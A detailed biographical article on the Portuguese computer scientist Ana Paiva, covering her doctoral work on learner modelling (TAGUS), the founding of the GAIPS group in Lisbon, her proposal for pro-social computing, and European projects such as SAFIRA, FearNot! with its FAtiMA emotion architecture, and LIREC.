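# Ana Paiva: from student modelling to founding and leading the GAIPS research group in Lisbon

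## How did Ana Paiva come to artificial intelligence, and what was her doctoral work?

Ana Paiva is a Portuguese computer scientist and Full Professor of Artificial Intelligence at Instituto Superior Técnico (IST), the engineering school of the University of Lisbon. She works on agents, which are programs on a screen or in a robot that perceive their surroundings and choose their own actions. She is especially interested in agents that interact with people. She founded the research group GAIPS in 2000 and was Portugal's Secretary of State for Science from April 2024 to June 2025.

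She has also held a research post at INESC-ID since January 2000, according to Ciência Vitae, the Portuguese platform for researchers' official CVs. INESC-ID is a Lisbon research institute for computing and electrical engineering where many IST professors do their research. It grew out of an older organisation called INESC.

Paiva first studied computer users, particularly pupils being taught by a computer. An intelligent tutoring system is a program that tries to do some of what a private tutor does, working out why a pupil went wrong and choosing what to do next. Around 1990, researchers usually described such a system as having four parts: an interface with the pupil, the subject matter, the teaching methods and the student model (or learner model). The student model is the program's record of what the pupil appears to know, believe wrongly or be able to do.

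Subtraction shows why a tutor needs that record. Suppose two pupils both write 52 − 37 = 25, where the right answer is 15. One always takes the smaller digit from the larger, so 7 − 2 gives the 5. The other correctly borrows a ten, so 12 − 7 gives the 5, but forgets to take that ten off the 50. A program that only marks answers treats the two pupils alike, although they need different lessons.

### Lisbon: electrical engineering and a first look at AI

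Paiva told DEI, IST's computer science department, that she had wanted to be an astronaut and chose electrical engineering because she thought it might let her work on computers that could take people into space. She graduated in 1987. She had begun teaching as a tutor while still an undergraduate, and in those early years taught numerical methods and introductory programming in Pascal.

Paiva came to AI at the end of her degree, while she was an intern at INESC. She stayed at IST for a master's under Helder Coelho, whom she calls one of the pioneers of AI in Portugal. As a master's student she went to IJCAI, one of the field's main international conferences, where she first saw John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Rodney Brooks.

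In the interview, Paiva says that her master's work explored AI in intelligent buildings, while Ciência Vitae lists its title as "User Modeling in Organisations", with the year 1991. Both may be right, since a building that adapts to the people working in it needs some model of them, but the title is firmer evidence because it is a formal record and the interview is a recollection from decades later. A 1992 workshop paper by Paiva and Coelho, on user models built from stereotypes, also suggests that the master's work was on user modelling. A user model is the same kind of record as a student model, but kept for any user of a computer system. A stereotype is a ready-made set of assumptions about a class of people, such as beginners, which the program applies to a new user until it has better information. Stereotypes appear again in her doctoral work.

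### Lancaster: the doctorate

She left for Britain during an "AI winter", a period when funding and interest fall after expectations are disappointed. It followed the commercial failure of many expert systems in the late 1980s. Colleagues often advised her to change topic, but she told DEI that she stayed because she was fascinated by "uncovering aspects of the human mind" and using them to engineer an artificial one. Her doctorate at Lancaster University was in AI for education, on what she now describes as problems of personalisation.

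Paiva's thesis is titled "Dynamic User and Learner Modeling". Ciência Vitae dates it to 1996, while some biographical entries give 1995. Her own website, *Prof. Ana Paiva*, gives 1992–1996 for the doctorate as a whole, as does *Ana Paiva*, from the Academia das Ciências de Lisboa, but the two biographies share so much wording that they hardly count as separate evidence. The most likely explanation for the two thesis dates is that she submitted it late in 1995 and received the degree in 1996, as often happens, and that different entries use different dates. This is an inference, because none of them gives the exact date of either event.

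Paiva's doctoral supervisor was probably John Self, a leading British researcher on student modelling, though no known record of the thesis names its supervisor. Self co-wrote the first three papers, from 1994 and 1995, in *Ana Paiva 0001*, her entry in dblp, the main computer science bibliography. Self is also the named supervisor of another Lancaster doctorate from those years, Nichols's *Intelligent student systems* (1993). Roger Hartley, a British specialist in computer-based learning, co-wrote two of Paiva's papers from this period, but this shows only that they collaborated.

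"Dynamic" in the thesis title refers to the hard part of the problem. The program's model of a pupil may be wrong from the start, or it may go out of date as the pupil learns. Two short papers at the 1994 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence dealt with this. *On the dynamic of Learner Models* (Paiva, Self and Hartley, 1994) was about how such models change, and *A Learner Model Reason Maintenance System* (Paiva and Self, 1994) was about the mechanism for keeping them consistent, which became a component of a larger system.

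### TAGUS

The larger system was TAGUS, short for "Theory and Applications for General User/Learner-modeling Systems" and also the English name of Lisbon's river. Paiva and Self described it in a thirty-page article in *User Modeling and User-Adapted Interaction*. dblp lists the article in volume 4, issue 3, published in 1995. Citations that give 1994 use the volume's nominal year.

Paiva and Self wanted to represent learners in a way that included metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, such as checking an answer or noticing that a method is not working. They also wanted to collect the techniques that different modelling programs shared and offer them as ready-made services. Someone building a tutor for algebra or French could then use the same modelling system instead of writing one from scratch.

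TAGUS runs on a cycle with two stages. Acquisition turns what the learner does into assumptions about the learner. Maintenance keeps the growing collection of assumptions consistent and up to date. The parts of the system divide this work among them:

- The user or learner model is the store of assumptions. TAGUS writes each one as a formula in first-order logic, with an operator attached that marks what type of assumption it is.
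- A set of maintenance functions adds to the store and changes it.
- The acquisition engine looks for assumptions that would explain the learner's behaviour. For unexpected behaviour it can draw on a library of known misconceptions.
- The reason maintenance system keeps track of which assumptions depend on which others.
- The meta-reasoner works a level higher, on reasoning itself, in keeping with the aim of representing metacognition.
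- Two interfaces connect TAGUS to the outside. It had two kinds of client, people trying out modelling methods and application programs, and presumably each had an interface of its own.

The subtraction pupil can illustrate the cycle, using invented details that are not from the article. Say the model already contains the assumption, based on last week's exercises, that the pupil can add two-digit numbers. The pupil now writes 52 − 37 = 25. The acquisition engine searches its library and finds the two faulty procedures described earlier, both of which produce 25. Suppose it selects the simpler one, that the pupil always takes the smaller digit from the larger, and adds this to the model.

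The new assumption implies that the pupil does not know how to borrow and that, when asked for 64 − 28, the pupil will take 4 from 8 and 2 from 6, and answer 44. TAGUS could make such predictions by reasoning forward from the contents of the model, in effect simulating the learner. The sum is also a good test, because a pupil with the other fault, who borrows but forgets to reduce the tens, would answer 46.

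The pupil answers 36, which is correct. If the model includes the assumption that the pupil follows one rule consistently, it now contains a contradiction, and the program must withdraw something. The reason maintenance system has stored the grounds for each assumption, so the program can withdraw the faulty rule and find everything that depended on that rule alone. It removes the conclusion that the pupil cannot borrow, along with any prediction the rule had generated for the next sum, such as 35 for 71 − 46. It keeps the assumption about addition, which has other support. Without the stored grounds, the program would have to keep conclusions based on the withdrawn rule or discard the whole model and start again.

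The machinery does not determine why the prediction failed. The first answer may have been a slip, or the pupil may have learned to borrow in between. The pupil may also have checked the first answer by adding 25 and 37, got 62 instead of 52, and switched method. This last possibility involves metacognition, which a model that records only subtraction rules cannot represent. That is a fair argument for Paiva and Self's first aim, but including metacognition also makes the modelling harder, because a program has access to a pupil's answers and very little of the checking behind them.

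TAGUS was also meant to work as a server, a program that answers requests from other programs. A tutoring program could query it about whether a pupil knows how to borrow, or what the pupil would probably answer to 64 − 28, without having to maintain the student model itself. These exchanges used the same language that Paiva and Self had designed for writing the models. They called the outside programs "external agents", and their bibliography includes the specification of KQML, a language for communication between software agents, and a 1994 article on such agents. Paiva was already using the vocabulary of agents in her work on student models a few years before agents became the centre of her career.

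Other researchers were building general tools at the same time. The issue of the journal that carried TAGUS opened with um, a toolkit by the Australian computer scientist Judy Kay, and the previous issue included BGP-MS, a system by Alfred Kobsa and Wolfgang Pohl, according to dblp. Kay's toolkit stored simple attribute-value pairs, each with a list of the evidence for it. The logical formulas in TAGUS took more work to write but supported chains of inference, which simulating a learner requires. The next issue contained Albert Corbett and John Anderson's paper on knowledge tracing, which estimates the probability that a pupil has mastered each skill and revises the estimate after every answer. A surprising answer changes the estimate without requiring the system to retract anything. Tutoring systems later used knowledge tracing much more widely than logical models like TAGUS.

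Paiva and Self built TAGUS as a working program, in layers, with functions for handling the model at the core and the services on the outside. Their article aims to describe the design and give examples of what it does. Its summary mentions no trial with pupils, and no measurement of how often the system's diagnoses were right or whether they helped anyone learn. There is no trace of such a trial from the two 1994 conference papers either. The doctoral work therefore offers a design and an implementation, with the educational benefit still only hoped for.

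### Showing the model to others

A program can use a learner model without the pupil knowing that it exists. *Externalising Learner Models* (Paiva, Self and Hartley, 1995), an eight-page paper presented at that year's world conference on AI in education, discusses making the model visible. Externalising a learner model means putting what the program has stored for its own use into a form that the learner or a teacher can read. A formula in logic is useless to a nine-year-old, so the program has to translate it, perhaps into a sentence such as "you seem to take the smaller digit from the larger one". A system that stores the grounds for its assumptions can also show which answers led to them.

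Bull and Pain (1995) presented a similar idea at the same conference. *Did i say what i Think i Said* describes a student model that learners could inspect and dispute. The learner and the program could argue over what the learner knew, which Bull and Pain intended partly as a way to make the model more accurate. The system, Mr Collins, covered only twelve rules for placing pronouns in European Portuguese, and asked learners how confident they were in each sentence they wrote. Its designers had also examined five weeks of homework by 47 learners of Portuguese to see in what order people pick up the rules, while the account of TAGUS describes no such contact with real learners.

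Models of this kind later became known as "open learner models". Some only let learners view the contents, some let them negotiate changes, and some let them edit the contents directly. The usual arguments for open models are that seeing the model prompts learners to reflect on what they know, that their corrections improve the model, and that people have a right to see data held about them.

It is hard to say how much of this goes back to Paiva's paper, but a modest share is the safest estimate. Susan Bull was already publishing on Mr Collins in 1993, two years before Paiva's paper. Part of that system's early design drew on a 1991 paper by Geoff Cumming and John Self, which suggested that the learner and the program agree on a plan so that the program need not guess the learner's. Self, who was Paiva's co-author, was therefore one of several influences on Bull's work. He pursued open models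 further with Vania Dimitrova and Paul Brna in a 1999 paper on models that the learner and the system maintain together. Later work in the same circle cites both that paper and Paiva's.

Other people also ran tests with students. Flexi-OLM, an open learner model for students of C programming at the University of Birmingham, let them view their model in seven formats. Of 67 students who had used it, 62 said they wanted to see their problem areas and 58 their misconceptions. Those figures show that students wanted this information, but not whether it helped them learn.

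Paiva returned to Lisbon in 1997 as an assistant professor at IST. According to Ciência Vitae, she and Bull worked together again on a 2013 paper about empathic virtual and robotic tutors, written with six colleagues.

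## How did she build GAIPS, and who worked with her?

When Paiva returned in 1997, IST was still setting up the computer science department she would work in, which became official in 1998. According to Ciência Vitae, she became associate professor in February 2006 and full professor in March 2013. In 2011, she gained the *agregação*, a Portuguese qualification above the doctorate that candidates for full professor need. She told DEI that she had coordinated a master's degree and the doctoral programme in computer science, and had served as the department's vice-president for postgraduate studies.

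When she returned from Lancaster, she had the freedom to create courses. One was Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems. In a multiagent system, several agents act in the same environment. After a later sabbatical at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, she started a course in social robotics, the study of robots that interact with people through speech, gaze, gesture or expression. She did not give DEI dates for the sabbatical or the course, but the course was running by 2018. Paiva announced in *News* that two conferences had accepted papers that year based on its students' work, one about shaking hands with a robot and the other about robots that collaborate with blind people. She also taught affective computing, which deals with emotions in people and machines, and a course on the social and ethical consequences of computing.

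### A group with two names

GAIPS won its first projects and took on its first doctoral students in the year Paiva founded it, according to the group's *Our History*. Those projects, DIVILAB and SAFIRA, both had European funding, although *Our History* describes SAFIRA as national.

Paiva had a small team before that. Carlos Martinho, then a master's student, did technical development for an interactive story about two virtual dolphins, Tristão and Isolda, at Expo'98, the world's fair in Lisbon. He and Paiva published a paper on the dolphins' personalities in 1999, according to Ciência Vitae. In her *Preface* (2000) to a book on affective interactions, signed that February, Paiva thanked her colleagues in the "INESC-GAIVA group" and singled out Martinho and Marco Vala for their help. Both later worked in GAIPS, so GAIVA was probably an earlier name for the same team, but no known document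 explains the initials or records the change.

GAIPS was originally the "Intelligent Agents and Synthetic Characters group", the name Prada (2016) used in *PhD position at GAIPS / INESC-ID*, which advertised a place there. A synthetic character is an agent that appears on screen with a body, behaviour and often emotions. The initials match the Portuguese version of the name, which would be *Grupo de Agentes Inteligentes e Personagens Sintéticas*. The group is now called the Group on AI for People and Society, which has the same initials. INESC-ID was using "AI for People and Society" for the research area by February 2022, so the name probably changed between 2016 and that date.

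In 2002 Paiva moved to Taguspark, IST's campus in Oeiras, west of Lisbon, while builders were still working on it. Plastic sheets served as walls beside her office and kept the rain out of the corridor. The group developed there and got its first robot in 2005, a desktop robot with a cat's face called iCat. More than 20 robots have followed or replaced it.

GAIPS counts more than 70 projects and more than 70 doctorates since 2000. Paiva told DEI that she had led or taken part in more than three dozen projects, and her list, *Students*, has 27 former doctoral students and two current ones. Most of the group's doctorates must therefore have had other supervisors, several of whom had been her students. At least 20 of her 27 former students also had another supervisor. That count includes Pedro Sequeira, whom *Students* lists as hers alone but GAIPS's older list, *Supervision*, lists as shared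 with Francisco Melo.

### The people

Martinho stayed, and his 2007 doctoral thesis was about how anticipation can make a character seem more alive. He proposed a mechanism that predicts what a character is about to sense and turns the difference between the prediction and what the character actually senses into an emotional signal, so that the character can look surprised or disappointed. He later supervised students with Paiva, including Raul Paradeda, who worked on robots that tell stories and try to persuade their listeners.

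Rui Prada finished his doctorate under Paiva in 2005, the first that GAIPS produced. His thesis was about teams of people and synthetic characters, and games have remained his main field. He and Martinho wrote a Portuguese textbook on game design. João Dias, another early student, worked on the emotions of characters in stories. His master's thesis was about FearNot!, a program in which children meet virtual characters involved in bullying. That program led to FAtiMA, software that gives a character emotions by evaluating events against the character's goals. Dias, Prada and Paiva were still developing FAtiMA more than a decade later.

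Iolanda Leite wrote her master's thesis on the iCat as a chess tutor. Paiva and Martinho then supervised her doctorate, completed in 2013, on how people's relations with artificial companions develop over long periods. She went on to Yale University and Disney Research, and is now at KTH, the technical university in Stockholm.

Other collaborators came from different fields. Francisco Melo, also a professor at IST, brought expertise in machine learning. With Aude Billard of EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, he and Paiva supervised Hang Yin's thesis on how robots can learn movements from human demonstrations. Melo and Paiva also supervised Filipa Correia's thesis on groups of humans and robots. Patrícia Arriaga, a psychologist at Iscte, another Lisbon university, worked with Paiva on creativity, humour and empathy. According to INESC-ID, Arriaga was the main supervisor of Patrícia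 Alves-Oliveira's thesis on robots and creativity, and Paiva was co-supervisor. Arriaga and Correia also wrote a 2021 handbook chapter with Paiva, *Empathy and Prosociality in Social Agents*.

Francisco C. Santos studies cooperation with evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread through a population when people copy whoever is doing well. He, Paiva and Jorge Pacheco supervised Fernando P. Santos, whose 2018 thesis on reputation and cooperation won the Victor Lesser award for dissertations on autonomous agents. Without the two Santoses, the group would probably have kept designing individual characters and robots, because its work on whole populations depends on their methods.

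### Who leads it now

Paiva says on her website that she led GAIPS for twenty years, so she probably stopped in about 2020, the year she left for a fellowship at Harvard. Melo led the group at some point after her. In January 2024, INESC-ID's *INESC ID has two members at Técnico new Governing Board* described him as the head of GAIPS when he became IST's vice-president for academic affairs. He may have given up the group because of the new job, but the dates of both handovers are uncertain.

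Two of Paiva's first doctoral students, Prada and Martinho, run GAIPS in 2026. GAIPS's *Rui Prada* gives Prada's title as group leader, and INESC-ID's *Artificial Intelligence for People and Society* lists him as scientific coordinator and Martinho as vice-coordinator.

### From one user to a society

Research on human-robot interaction typically pairs one robot with one person. AMIGOS, a Portuguese-funded project that Paiva led from 2016 to 2019, put a robot with several people and studied the role of emotions, according to GAIPS's *Ongoing Projects*. In *Ready Team Player One*, a keynote at a leading conference on agents, Paiva (2018) argued that work on robots in groups would lead to more "humane" AI. Prada's thesis had already dealt with mixed teams thirteen years earlier. By 2018, Paiva was also asking whether machines could make people treat each other better.

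In *Engineering Pro-Sociality with Autonomous Agents*, Paiva, Santos and Santos (2018) argue for a new field on this question. Prosocial behaviour is behaviour that benefits others, such as helping or sharing, and they are interested in cases where the person has to give something up. They call computing that supports and promotes such acts "pro-social computing".

Paiva and colleagues start by objecting that engineers often design autonomous machines as if people simply maximise personal gain, even though people give blood and stop to help strangers with directions. Cooperation still fails often enough to matter, because people can gain by not cooperating. Suppose four people have €10 each and can pay into a pot, which someone doubles and shares out equally. If all four pay in everything, each ends with €20. But if one keeps the €10 while the others pay in everything, that player gets €15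 from the pot and ends with €25. Everyone therefore has a reason to hold back, and if everyone does, each is left with €10. Economists call this a public goods game, and Paiva and colleagues see the same structure in climate agreements, voluntary vaccination and the overuse of antibiotics.

They mainly propose that a few well-designed agents might lead a large population to cooperate. In an invented example, ten neighbours share a path, but each will help clear it only if at least three others are already helping, so nobody starts. If three machines help unconditionally, all ten neighbours join in. The machines can then leave, because each neighbour now sees nine others at work. Paiva and colleagues list several ways agents could have this influence, including making people's actions more visible, spreading information about reputations, and building empathy with people.

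The example works only if people respond to a machine's help as they would to a neighbour's. They may instead stay at home because they think the machines will do the job. Paiva and colleagues raise this problem when they discuss the bystander effect, the tendency of people to help less when more others are watching. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané explained that people fear embarrassment, take their cue from others who do nothing, and feel that responsibility is spread across everyone present. Paiva and colleagues ask whether a robot counts as one of the onlookers. If it does, adding robots could make people less helpful, but the paper has no data to answer the question.

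Fairness raises a similar difficulty. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. People often turn down low offers, and brain studies link unfair offers from other people to anger and disgust. People may react differently to a machine if they do not hold it responsible for being unfair.

Paiva and colleagues draw on evidence of uneven strength. They cite an experiment by Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis (2017) in which bots that sometimes acted at random helped groups of people to coordinate. The experiment supports the idea that a few simple agents can change what a group achieves. But its players all wanted the same outcome and gave up nothing to reach it, whereas prosocial behaviour means giving something up. Paiva and colleagues also rely on findings that people cooperate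 more when they decide quickly. A replication in 21 laboratories, published in 2017, had found almost no difference in cooperation between people told to hurry and people told to wait, so those findings are a weak basis for design.

The research agenda moves from simulation towards real settings:

- Simulate large populations of agents to see when prosocial behaviour emerges.
- Run experiments in which people and agents face social dilemmas together.
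- Put agents with chosen behaviours, even pathological ones, into the simulations and watch the effect on everyone else.
- Test prosocial virtual agents with people in virtual worlds.
- Build prosocial robots and try them in physical spaces.

Such agents would need empathy, some ability to tell good behaviour from bad, and a theory of mind (a model of what others think and want). They would also compete with bots built to serve narrow interests, such as bots that spread misinformation.

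The paper reports no experiment of its own. It mentions transparency and accountability, but does not discuss who should decide which behaviour to encourage, or whether people should know that a machine is trying to influence them. Those are serious omissions in a plan to change how people act. The paper won first place in the Blue Sky track at AAAI, a major AI conference, in February 2018. The track was for ideas that could open new directions for research, according to the Computing Community Consortium's *Blue Sky Ideas Conference Track at AAAI-18* (2018). The prize therefore recognised the proposal but does not show that it works.

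### Trying it with people

*Exploring Prosociality in Human-Robot Teams* (2019), by Correia, Paiva and colleagues including Arriaga, Leite, Prada and Melo, describes an experiment with 70 participants at the offices of a large company. Each participant joined two robots in a game similar to the one with the pot. In each of five rounds, every player chose between contributing to the team's goal and pursuing an individual one. One robot always contributed and the other never did. The researchers arranged for some teams to win and others to lose.

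Participants rated the cooperative robot's social qualities more highly than the selfish robot's, whether they won or lost. They clearly distinguished between the robots on competence, credit or blame, and desirability as a future partner only when their team lost. People seem to mind a selfish teammate much less when the team succeeds anyway. This is a little worrying for designers, since a robot that free-rides in a successful team may face no consequences.

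The experiment measured what people thought of the robots. It could not test the 2018 paper's central proposal, that a generous robot makes people more generous, because every participant played with the same pair of robots, one cooperative and one selfish. There was no comparison group without a cooperative robot.

Another 2019 paper, *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents*, by the two Santoses, Pacheco and Paiva, came closer. It used a version of the ultimatum game in which a whole group votes on the offer. In an online experiment, people made fairer offers when more members of the group had to accept. In a mathematical model, adding agents with fixed prosocial behaviour helped fairness spread. This is the effect predicted in the 2018 paper, but artificial agents were included only in the model.

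### The 2022 keynote

Paiva described this direction herself in July 2022, in her keynote "Engineering sociality and collaboration in AI systems" at IJCAI in Vienna. She had first attended the conference as a master's student. According to Robohub's *#IJCAI invited talk* (2022), she described a "hybrid society" in which people and AI systems work together. She divided social ability into three parts: understanding other people, communicating and forming relationships with them, and social responsibility, which includes following norms and acting morally. The third part covers the concerns of the 2018 paper, which makes them part of her general definition of social intelligence in machines.

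One of her examples came from education, the subject of her doctorate. Her team wanted children to improve their handwriting by teaching a robot to write. They first trained a robotic arm to draw letters and studied the mistakes that children make, so that the robot could make them too. The arm was too big and dangerous for a classroom, so the children worked with a Nao, a small humanoid robot, which only moved its arm as if writing. Twenty-four Portuguese-speaking children took part in four sessions over a few weeks. The robot's writing improved for some children and stayed the same for others.

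The children in the group whose robot learned improved significantly, and bad handwriting did not make children like the robot less. With so few children, the result is only suggestive, and improvement in one group does not by itself show that this group did better than the other. Paiva told DEI that the keynote reflected many years of research on cooperation and would never have happened without the students and faculty of GAIPS.

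## Which European projects did she lead, and what did they produce?

European Union grants paid for much of what GAIPS built. These grants usually go to a consortium of universities, institutes and companies in several countries. One partner coordinates the project, deals with the European Commission and is responsible for the results. A local principal investigator leads the work at each of the other partners.

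Of the ten European projects below, SAFIRA is the only one Paiva clearly coordinated. For seven of the others, CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists a coordinator outside Portugal. Ciência Vitae omits SAFIRA but lists Paiva as "principal investigator" on nine European projects, all with INESC-ID as the host. That title is accurate for INESC-ID's share of the work, but it could easily suggest that she led the whole consortium.

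| Project | Years | Coordinator | Paiva's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVILAB | 2000–2003 | Uncertain | Local principal investigator |
| SAFIRA | 2000–2002 | INESC, Lisbon | Project coordinator |
| VICTEC | 2002–2005 | University of Salford (Ruth Aylett) | Probably local principal investigator |
| MindRACES | 2004–2007 | Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies, Rome | Local principal investigator |
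| eCIRCUS | 2006–2009 | Heriot-Watt University, Edinburgh (Ruth Aylett) | Local principal investigator |
| LIREC | 2008–2012 | Queen Mary, University of London (Peter McOwan) | Local principal investigator |
| EMOTE | 2012–2016 | University of Birmingham (Ginevra Castellano) | Local principal investigator |
| ANIMATAS | 2018–2022 | Sorbonne Université, Paris | Local principal investigator |
| TAILOR | 2020–2024 | Linköping University, Sweden | Coordinator of one work package |
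| EMPOWER | 2022–2025 | Probably the University of Valencia | Local principal investigator |

DIVILAB developed virtual laboratories for science teaching. *A proposal to support the design of experimental learning activities* (Verdejo, Barros and Rodríguez-Artacho, 2001) lists INESC among seven partners but doesn't say who coordinated them. In *Older projects*, Paiva calls herself "a PI" of DIVILAB, which fits a local role. The 2001 paper describes a chemistry course at UNED, Spain's open university, where students did all their laboratory work in one stay of three to six days and arrived without having looked at the instructions. The plan was for them to practise together online beforehand.

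### SAFIRA

GAIPS's *SAFIRA* lists the European Commission as the project's funder, and CORDIS lists a coordinator in Lisbon. In *The Safira project (2000-2002)*, Paiva says she coordinated it and calls it the first EU project in affective computing, though she told DEI it was one of the first.

The seven partners were INESC and ADETTI in Portugal, Imperial College in London, the German research centres DFKI and GMD, the Swedish Institute of Computer Science, and the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Their practical aim was a toolkit that other programmers could use to build characters with emotions. They also wanted to find out when emotions make a character behave more rationally. This idea came from the neuroscientist António Damásio, who had argued that people who lose normal emotional responses through brain damage often make worse decisions.

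*Safira* (Paiva, André and colleagues, 2001) describes a toolkit with four kinds of component. The first collects information about the user's feelings, the second produces the character's own emotions, and the third expresses them. The fourth is a messaging system that lets the others exchange data even if they run on different machines or are written in different programming languages.

The partners built three demonstrators to test the toolkit. James the Butler was a character for online shopping that was meant to model the customer's emotions and react to them. In the Influencing Machine, a museum installation, visitors put art postcards into a mailbox. The machine treated each card as expressing certain emotions, which changed its mood and stage of development. It responded with childlike drawings, from scribbles to simple human figures.

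FantasyA was a role-playing game in which players advanced by getting their character to show the right emotions. In 2001 the partners were experimenting with a plush toy as the controller, which became SenToy, a soft doll with sensors inside. The player made the doll act out one of six emotions, for example by bending it forward for sadness or putting its hands over its eyes for fear. To choose the gestures, the designers ran sessions in which people expressed emotions with a doll while a hidden person controlled the on-screen character.

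In the finished game, two wizards fought a duel. Players could not order an attack directly. Their wizard's actions depended on the emotion they expressed through SenToy and the state of the duel. In tests, people enjoyed the doll but had trouble working out why the characters acted as they did. Indirect control makes this confusion predictable, since a player who loses cannot tell whether the doll misread the gesture or the wizard acted for its own reasons.

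SAFIRA was productive as engineering, but its three demonstrators were badly suited to its scientific question of whether emotions help a machine to reason. They could show how people respond to a machine with emotions. To show that emotions help it reason, the partners would have needed to run the same character with and without emotions and compare its decisions.

### FearNot!

Paiva's longest foreign collaboration has been with Ruth Aylett, a British computer scientist. Aylett coordinated VICTEC from Salford, then its successor, eCIRCUS, from Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh. VICTEC's main product was FearNot!, a program about bullying for children aged 8 to 12. Heriot-Watt's *Projects* gives the program's full name as "Fun with Empathic Agents reaching Novel outcomes in Teaching".

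A child watches a bullying episode in a virtual school. The victim then goes to the library and asks the child what to do. The child might suggest ignoring the bully, hitting back or telling someone, and the next episode shows what happens. According to CORDIS's *Kids learn to empathise with others via video games*, the scenarios drew on accounts from children who had been bullied. Each child saw one case of physical bullying and one of relational bullying, which works through exclusion or gossip.

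In *Animated characters in bullying intervention*, Woods, Hall and colleagues had an early prototype evaluated by 76 people, who found the story believable and the conversation interesting but rated the characters' movement poorly. This was useful for a project with a small animation budget, although a believable story does not show that the prototype would change behaviour at school.

João Dias and Paiva gave each character in FearNot! its own model of emotion and reasoning rather than a script, which would have required the designers to write an episode for every combination of scenario and advice. They described the model in *Feeling and Reasoning* (2005), and it became FAtiMA, the FearNot! Affective Mind Architecture.

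FAtiMA uses a psychological theory by Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins, in which emotions result from appraisal, a person's evaluation of events against their own goals and standards. Suppose that Luke, the bully, knocks the books of John, the victim, onto the floor. The numbers below are invented, but the steps are FAtiMA's:

1. **Appraisal.** John's rules rate the event as undesirable for John and Luke's action as blameworthy.
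2. **Emotion.** An undesirable event produces distress, and blame for someone else's action produces reproach. Together they can produce anger. Say the event has the potential to cause distress of 7. John has a threshold of 2 for distress, so the distress John feels is 7 − 2 = 5, and it then fades over time. A tougher character with a threshold of 8 would feel none.
3. **Reaction.** Strong distress can trigger an immediate response without any planning, such as crying.
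4. **Planning.** John also has goals, such as making Luke stop, and looks for plans to achieve them. John gives hitting back a 20 per cent chance of success. If success and failure both have an importance of 10, the plan produces hope of 0.2 × 10 = 2 and fear of 0.8 × 10 = 8.
5. **Coping.** Because fear is much stronger than hope, John is likely to drop the plan and try another, such as telling a teacher. John can also cope by changing how the situation looks from the inside, for example by deciding that the goal does not matter much.

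Emotion here helps choose between plans, which is close to what SAFIRA was meant to study. A few settings also determine each character's personality. The same event makes one character cry and another fight because their thresholds and goals differ. The child's advice can influence what John tries, but John may still be too frightened to go through with it, and hitting back may fail. The weakness is that a designer has to supply the rules, goals and thresholds by hand, and a badly chosen number can make a character behave oddly in a situation nobody tested.

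### The school trial

eCIRCUS ran from March 2006 to February 2009. Its partners extended FearNot!, took it into schools and built a second game, ORIENT, about understanding other cultures. The main test of FearNot! is *Virtual learning intervention to reduce bullying victimization in primary school* (2010), by Maria Sapouna and colleagues, including Aylett and Paiva. It covered 1,129 children, with an average age of almost nine, at 27 primary schools in the UK and Germany. One group used FearNot! for three sessions of about half an hour over three weeks. The other group had to wait until the study was over. The children reported whether other pupils were bullying them before the sessions, one week afterwards and four weeks afterwards.

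After one week, children who had been victims at the start and had used FearNot! were 1.41 times as likely to have escaped bullying as victims in the waiting group. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.02 to 1.81, so the real effect could have been very small. The effect did not last to four weeks.

In the UK, victims who used the program were 1.9 times as likely to escape, but the German results alone showed no significant effect. Children who interacted more with the virtual victim were somewhat more likely to escape, as expected if the program worked, but keener or more confident children may have interacted more.

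A short-term effect is respectable for an intervention of about 90 minutes, and few educational games of the time had a controlled trial of this size. The trial is still weak evidence that FearNot! reduces bullying, because it relied on the children's own reports and people who had developed the program helped to evaluate it. One of eCIRCUS's stated aims was a longitudinal study of its impact, but the follow-up lasted only four weeks, a small part of a school year.

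### What became of FAtiMA

FAtiMA outlasted the program it was built for. Dias, Samuel Mascarenhas and Paiva reorganised it as FAtiMA Modular, described in a 2014 chapter, so that developers could add or replace parts such as the method of appraisal. During RAGE, a European project on educational and training games, it was reworked into the FAtiMA Toolkit, a free, open-source set of tools intended for game developers who did not know the research behind it. Mascarenhas, Dias, Paiva and colleagues described the toolkit in 2022.

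By 2026 the approach looks dated in one respect, because FAtiMA chooses between lines that an author has written, while a language model can generate new dialogue. But a FAtiMA author can look up which rule made a character angry and change it, which is still an advantage in a program that talks to bullied nine-year-olds.

### LIREC and the chess-playing iCat

Paiva told DEI that GAIPS began working with social robots during LIREC. The work seems to have started earlier, because the iCat arrived three years before LIREC began, while the group was taking part in MindRACES. That project studied anticipation in robots and software, including its relation to emotion, which was also the subject of Carlos Martinho's thesis. The project received about €2.2 million from the EU (Falcone, 2004, *Mind RACES*).

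LIREC was much larger. CORDIS's *EU project to bridge emotional gap between robots and humans* puts the EU's contribution at €8.2 million, for partners in seven countries. Peter McOwan, a computer scientist at Queen Mary, University of London, coordinated the project. Its researchers investigated how people could form long-term relationships with artificial companions. One team in Hungary studied dogs as a model, and others worked on moving a companion's "mind" from a robot to a handheld device so that it would still seem to be the same companion.

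According to Chipperfield's *Exploring and Designing our Future Robot Companions* (2012), INESC-ID's main contribution was the software for that mind. FAtiMA was its starting point. Paiva's *The LIREC Project (2008-2012)* describes two settings in which her group used robots. In one, an iCat played chess with children, and in the other, a robot played the board game Risk against several people. Games suited the purpose because they give people a reason to come back, and because a robot can use the state of play to guess how players feel, for example that a child who has just lost a queen is probably unhappy.

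Iolanda Leite, Paiva and colleagues tested the iCat's empathic behaviour at a Portuguese primary school in *Modelling empathic behaviour in a robotic game companion for children* (2012). The robot estimated whether a child felt good or bad from the child's face and the position on the board. If the child seemed unhappy, the robot could offer encouragement, comment on the last move, suggest a good one or deliberately play badly.

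Forty children took part, divided among three versions of the robot. One did not respond to their feelings, another picked supportive responses at random, and the third learned which responses seemed to cheer up each child and used those more often.

Empathic behaviour generally improved how the children saw the robot, but badly chosen responses could have the opposite effect. For example, a child who notices that the robot is losing on purpose may feel patronised. With about 13 children per version, the study could at best detect large differences, and its evidence came largely from interviews and observation. It supports the idea that children notice and value this kind of attention, but does not give a reliable estimate of how much difference empathy makes.

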